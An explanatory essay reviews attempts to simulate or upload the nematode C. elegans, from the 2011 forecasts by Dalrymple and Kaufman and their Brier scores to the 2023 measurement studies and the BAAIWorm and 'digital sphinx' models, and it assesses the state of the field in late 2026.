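The 2021 post was niconiconi's first on LessWrong, and it gained a hundred upvotes within days. The site's editors promoted it to the front page as a "Curated" post. They remarked that people there usually assume that uploading is feasible, and that niconiconi had not argued otherwise. Some local groups used the post as reading for their meetings, and it eventually reached at least 227 points.

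niconiconi was disappointed by the lack of progress, but one reader suggested that it might be a good thing and was surprised that niconiconi treated emulation as so desirable. niconiconi, who did not read LessWrong regularly, remembered it as a place for many kinds of discussion about the future and asked whether its culture had changed.

LessWrong users later voted on which posts of 2021 had lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), 238 people voted, and niconiconi's post ranked 46th of the 149 that had at least one review. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023), the organiser, Raemon, gave it an honourable mention and $100.

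One reviewer praised the 2021 post as a study of a research field and of how technologically optimistic projects turn out, and admired niconiconi's willingness to revise it. The reviewer wanted more such posts on the site, but thought books collecting the year's best posts should favour more general lessons about reasoning.

Apparently in answer to this review, niconiconi explained that the post was meant to review progress on the worm and request information, not to make forecasts. niconiconi had learned of the research from Wikipedia about ten years earlier, remembered it at the start of 2020, wondered why it seemed stuck, and eventually searched LessWrong for an explanation. Some of the researchers were members there, so a post might draw an answer from one of them, and it did within a week.

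Readers still had good reason to treat the post as a lesson in forecasting, because it gives two predictions with dates and probabilities, describes how they failed, and ends its original text with a third. The later explanation also has mistakes. It dates Kaufman's post to 2010 and describes jefftk (Kaufman's username) as the lead researcher of one of the projects, a description that fits Dalrymple.

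Niconiconi admitted that the original version of the post was incomplete and had missed both Kaufman's 2014 post and the account of the 2020 talk, although both were on LessWrong. Niconiconi wrote that they would have been more patient in the first round of research if they had known how many people would read the post.

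## Whether the forecasts of 2011 came true

Neither Dalrymple nor Kaufman had said what would count as success, so anyone scoring their forecasts has to decide that first. Kaufman proposed a test in December 2014, after the website Science Alert reported that an international team had uploaded a roundworm.

### Kaufman's test

The story was about a Lego robot that Timothy Busbice, who worked on OpenWorm, had built and controlled with a program based on the worm's connectome. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman noted that Busbice seemed to have set every weight to either +1 or −1. Kaufman couldn't tell how Busbice knew which connections were positive and which were negative, and guessed that Busbice had borrowed settings that happened to work in the Hiroshima model.

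Real worms can learn, for example, to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek it out. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so Kaufman reasoned that they must be changing the weights of their existing connections. The robot's weights were fixed, as in every other worm simulation that he knew of, so it could not learn.

Kaufman suggested training two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scanning and simulating each worm. If the simulated worms responded as their originals had, that would be good progress. He also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn in the same way.

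A generic simulation fails this test because it uses the same weights for every worm, so all its simulated worms respond alike. With two groups of equal size, it gets one group right and the other wrong, which is no better than chance. The modellers should also not know how each worm was trained, or they could tune the weights until the right response appeared, as the Hiroshima group did for its model's response to pokes.

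Simulating a worm and uploading one are different goals. A generic model that could learn would be a very good simulation of the species, but it would lack anything a particular worm had learned before being scanned. A copy of a trained worm with frozen weights would retain what that worm had learned but couldn't learn anything new. Dalrymple's and Kaufman's forecasts required only simulation, the easier goal.

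One commenter objected to Kaufman's focus on weights, arguing that a single number probably can't describe a synapse and that neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that neurons release, probably matter too. Kaufman agreed that the weights were unlikely to be enough, but thought they were almost certainly necessary.

### Scoring the forecasts

Both of Dalrymple's dates passed without a complete functional simulation. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

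| Forecast made in 2011 | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple: simulation by 8 June 2014 | 76% | Wrong | (0.76 − 0)² = 0.578 |
| Dalrymple: simulation by 1 January 2020 | 99.8% | Wrong | (0.998 − 0)² = 0.996 |
| A commenter: no emulation of the worm by 2015 | 90% | Right | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.010 |

The first forecast was far off, and the second was almost as wrong as a forecast can be. Lowering both by 10 to 15 percentage points, as a reader had suggested, would have reduced the penalties only to about 0.37–0.44 and 0.72–0.81. The reader who offered to bet against Dalrymple at his own odds would have won.

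Kaufman's forecast of a worm simulation in about ten years also failed. He gave no number, but if "probably" meant 60 to 70%, the squared-error penalty would be 0.36 to 0.49. Any definition of "simulation" loose enough to make him right would also mean that the Hiroshima program had succeeded before he wrote. Nobody can yet score his claim that there will be no human uploads this century. In 2014 he thought the prospects for human emulation had got substantially worse, because computing power seemed to be growing more slowly than in 2011.

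### What happened to Nemaload

Dalrymple explained in comments under niconiconi's post in 2021 that he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, especially with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012. He said he had been even more overconfident that other people would continue the work.

Dalrymple believed that very little happened between 2014 and 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate on a summer internship in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT looked into the problem for a month, and Dalrymple guessed that this made up 3 to 8% of the global effort. If so, people worldwide spent only about 1 to 5.5 person-years on the problem in those four years. This estimate is rough, but it supports the complaint that Kaufman counted idle years as years of work.

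The project was also short of money. Its full budget was on the order of $1 million. Dalrymple raised on the order of $10,000 from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and then on the order of $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, who lost interest before the project was finished.

Dalrymple also explained why an ambitious academic would avoid such a project. He said he couldn't be sure why laboratories had not assigned people to it, since he was no longer involved, but he saw three likely reasons:

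- **It needed advances in too many fields.** Academics usually do best by improving one technique in their own speciality. Nemaload needed progress in at least six areas: worm genetics, optical engineering, computer vision, neuroanatomy, mathematical modelling and automated experimental design.
- **The results would not have seemed very scientific.** Dalrymple's final goal was much like Kaufman's test, to upload worms that had learned different behaviours and reproduce those behaviours in simulation. Success would have shown that neural dynamics somehow encode learned behaviour, which most neuroscientists already believe. Partial success would have been worth even less. A recording of half the neurons might reveal whether a worm was looking for food, but so would watching the worm.
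- **It had little connection to medicine.** The worm is not the preferred animal for studying any human neurological disorder, and many of the technical solutions would not work on an animal with a skull or billions of neurons.

Dalrymple thought that a project with one or two of these drawbacks might still attract a well-established researcher, but that a good supervisor would steer a student away from one with all three.

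The explanation persuasively accounts for why nobody took over, but a million dollars would probably not have made his first forecast come true. The later experiments that came closest to his plan relied on brighter calcium sensors, developed from 2013 onwards, and a method of colour-coding neurons, published in 2021. Nemaload would have had to find substitutes for both by June 2014. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also conclude that the technology of the time was too immature to supply the necessary data.

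Sources disagree about when Nemaload ended. According to Asterisk and niconiconi, Dalrymple abandoned it in 2012. But OpenWorm's history of the field dates the project from September 2011 to October 2013, and Zanichelli and colleagues also give 2013 as its last year. A commenter under Kaufman's 2014 post wrote that the last project update was a year old and that the code page had not changed since April 2014. Active work therefore probably ended in late 2013, with a little activity on the code afterwards.

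### OpenWorm after 2015

OpenWorm continued, but it didn't get the measurements it needed either. In 2015, Larson estimated that the project was 20 to 30% of the way to its goal. Its members then kept building the framework he had described in 2011. They combined Sibernetic, a simulation of the worm's body, with c302, a program that builds networks of model neurons at different levels of detail.

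The combined model can crawl, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals in it travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm can't respond to what its body senses. Work on feedback is under way. Experimenters have measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity, so the modellers fill many of the gaps with values from other species. Steering by chemicals or temperature, and learning, remain goals.

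OpenWorm has continued on a modest scale. In June 2023 it presented an update at the main *C. elegans* conference in Glasgow, where its members met groups collecting new experimental data. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* names one set of recordings published that year as the primary data for a stage of testing its models. Because Larson planned to build the framework first, the project had to wait years for other people to start measuring the missing values.

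### The measurements of 2023

In 2021 Dalrymple said he had found no published work that combined imaging of the worm's whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment of this kind on the neurons of the head. The team included Andrew Leifer, who as a graduate student had helped build the laser system that controlled swimming worms.

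The team bred worms whose neurons all carried a light-sensitive protein, a calcium sensor and coloured markers to tell the neurons apart. They held each worm still under a microscope and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes, while they recorded the others. They combined data from 113 worms to measure how one neuron responded to another in 23,433 pairs, counting each direction separately, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

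Only 1,310 pairs, or about 6%, met the strict standard for a functional connection, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, either directly or through other neurons. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory.

Randi and colleagues then tested how well the connectome could have predicted these results. They built a model from the wiring, with weights based on the anatomy and signs estimated from gene activity. The model predicted some of the strong responses, but overall its predictions of response size were worse than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons. Agreement remained poor even when the team fitted the weights and signs of the wired connections to the measurements.

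Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without direct connections, by releasing neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift to other cells. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling and identified 53 pairs of neurons whose communication seemed to depend on it entirely. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second. The commenter who told Kaufman in 2014 that weights would not be enough was right, and Dalrymple was right that the connectome reveals little on its own.

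A model built from the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy. The work is close to what Dalrymple had wanted to do but falls well short of his goal. The worms could not crawl, and their strain was unusually sluggish even when free to move. The team stimulated only one neuron at a time, so they could not see how two inputs combine. Responses varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign. The atlas averages over this variation, so it describes a typical worm's head and could not be used to upload an individual worm.

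In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded more than 60 freely moving worms with a microscope they built to follow each one. In a core set of 14 worms, each filmed for 16 minutes, they captured about 143 head neurons per animal.

They then fitted a model that predicted each neuron's activity from the worm's speed, head bending and feeding. About 83 of the 143 neurons carried information about at least one of these. Some tracked the worm's current behaviour, while others reflected its movements over roughly the past half-minute. About 30% of the neurons changed how they represented behaviour when the worm's state changed, so a simulation with one fixed set of responses would miss much of what these neurons do.

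The model predicts neural activity from behaviour, which is the reverse of what a simulation does. It also doesn't show whether a neuron causes a movement or only receives a signal about it. Answering that question requires stimulating neurons, which Randi and colleagues did, but their worms were not moving.

### BAAIWorm and the digital sphinx

The most complete recent attempt at a whole simulated worm is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team published on 16 December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model and adds the missing feedback, so the simulated worm senses its surroundings, moves, and then senses the change.

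Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network of 136 neurons, about 45% of the total, each divided into compartments and containing up to 14 types of ion channel. They checked five neuron models against electrical recordings from real cells and based the rest on groupings of neurons with similar functions. The simulated body has 96 muscles and moves towards food in a realistic zigzag.

The BAAIWorm team used a program to search for the strengths of the connections, as at Hiroshima, instead of measuring them. The model had to reproduce recorded brain activity, which is far more demanding than reproducing three responses to touch. The correlations between its neurons matched those in real recordings with a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of something new would be, because the team tuned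 the network to reproduce recorded activity. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) accordingly treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour and not as a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

The zigzag itself is even weaker evidence. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, with connection weights based on the number of synapses, and randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs, rewarding it for imitating real flies.

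The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a real fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well in place of the worm's brain. The editors of the journal eLife judged the paper's evidence solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

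The same problem arose in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the simulated brain only chose among a few behaviours, and ready-made controllers moved the body.

BAAIWorm is better grounded than the sphinx because it simulates the right animal's body and its designers compared its neurons with real ones. But lifelike crawling is weak evidence for BAAIWorm, or for any other worm simulation whose designers tuned it until it crawled.

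### The worm in late 2026

The claim of "no progress" was too strong in 2021, and it is clearly wrong about the measurements made since then. It is still accurate about uploading, because none of these models takes its values from an individual worm, so none could pass Kaufman's test.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording or model as covering the whole brain only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Nobody had recorded that many at once in any animal, and recordings in the worm covered about half. Zanichelli and colleagues also found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, despite evidence that these carry fast signals.

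Researchers now have about ten connectomes from individual worms, which show that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much this variation matters for a simulation.

More data would help. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the trend held. Even then, the networks would predict activity without sensing anything or controlling a body.

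Work published since that report has not closed these gaps. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Its developers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the responses with those in the 2023 atlas, which is a better check than watching a model crawl. In October 2026, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* simulated worm neurons on a chip designed to imitate neural circuits, but a lack of computing power was never the main obstacle. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

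The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) is more optimistic, and describes tools for mapping, stimulating and recording neurons as already working at the scale of the worm's entire nervous system. This is more plausible if it means that the tools can cover the whole system across many animals than if it means that anyone has recorded all of it in one. The essay calls for several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals. An upload would need the same combination, because a scientist would have to know both what a worm's neurons did while it was alive and how they were connected.

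Haspel and colleagues proposed a project of this general kind in 2023. They wanted to stimulate the worm's neurons systematically until they could describe how each one turns inputs into outputs, and then simulate the animal's full range of behaviour. They expected the experiments to take thousands of hours. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field two years later, the group had published no detailed budget, and no research organisation existed solely to emulate the worm.
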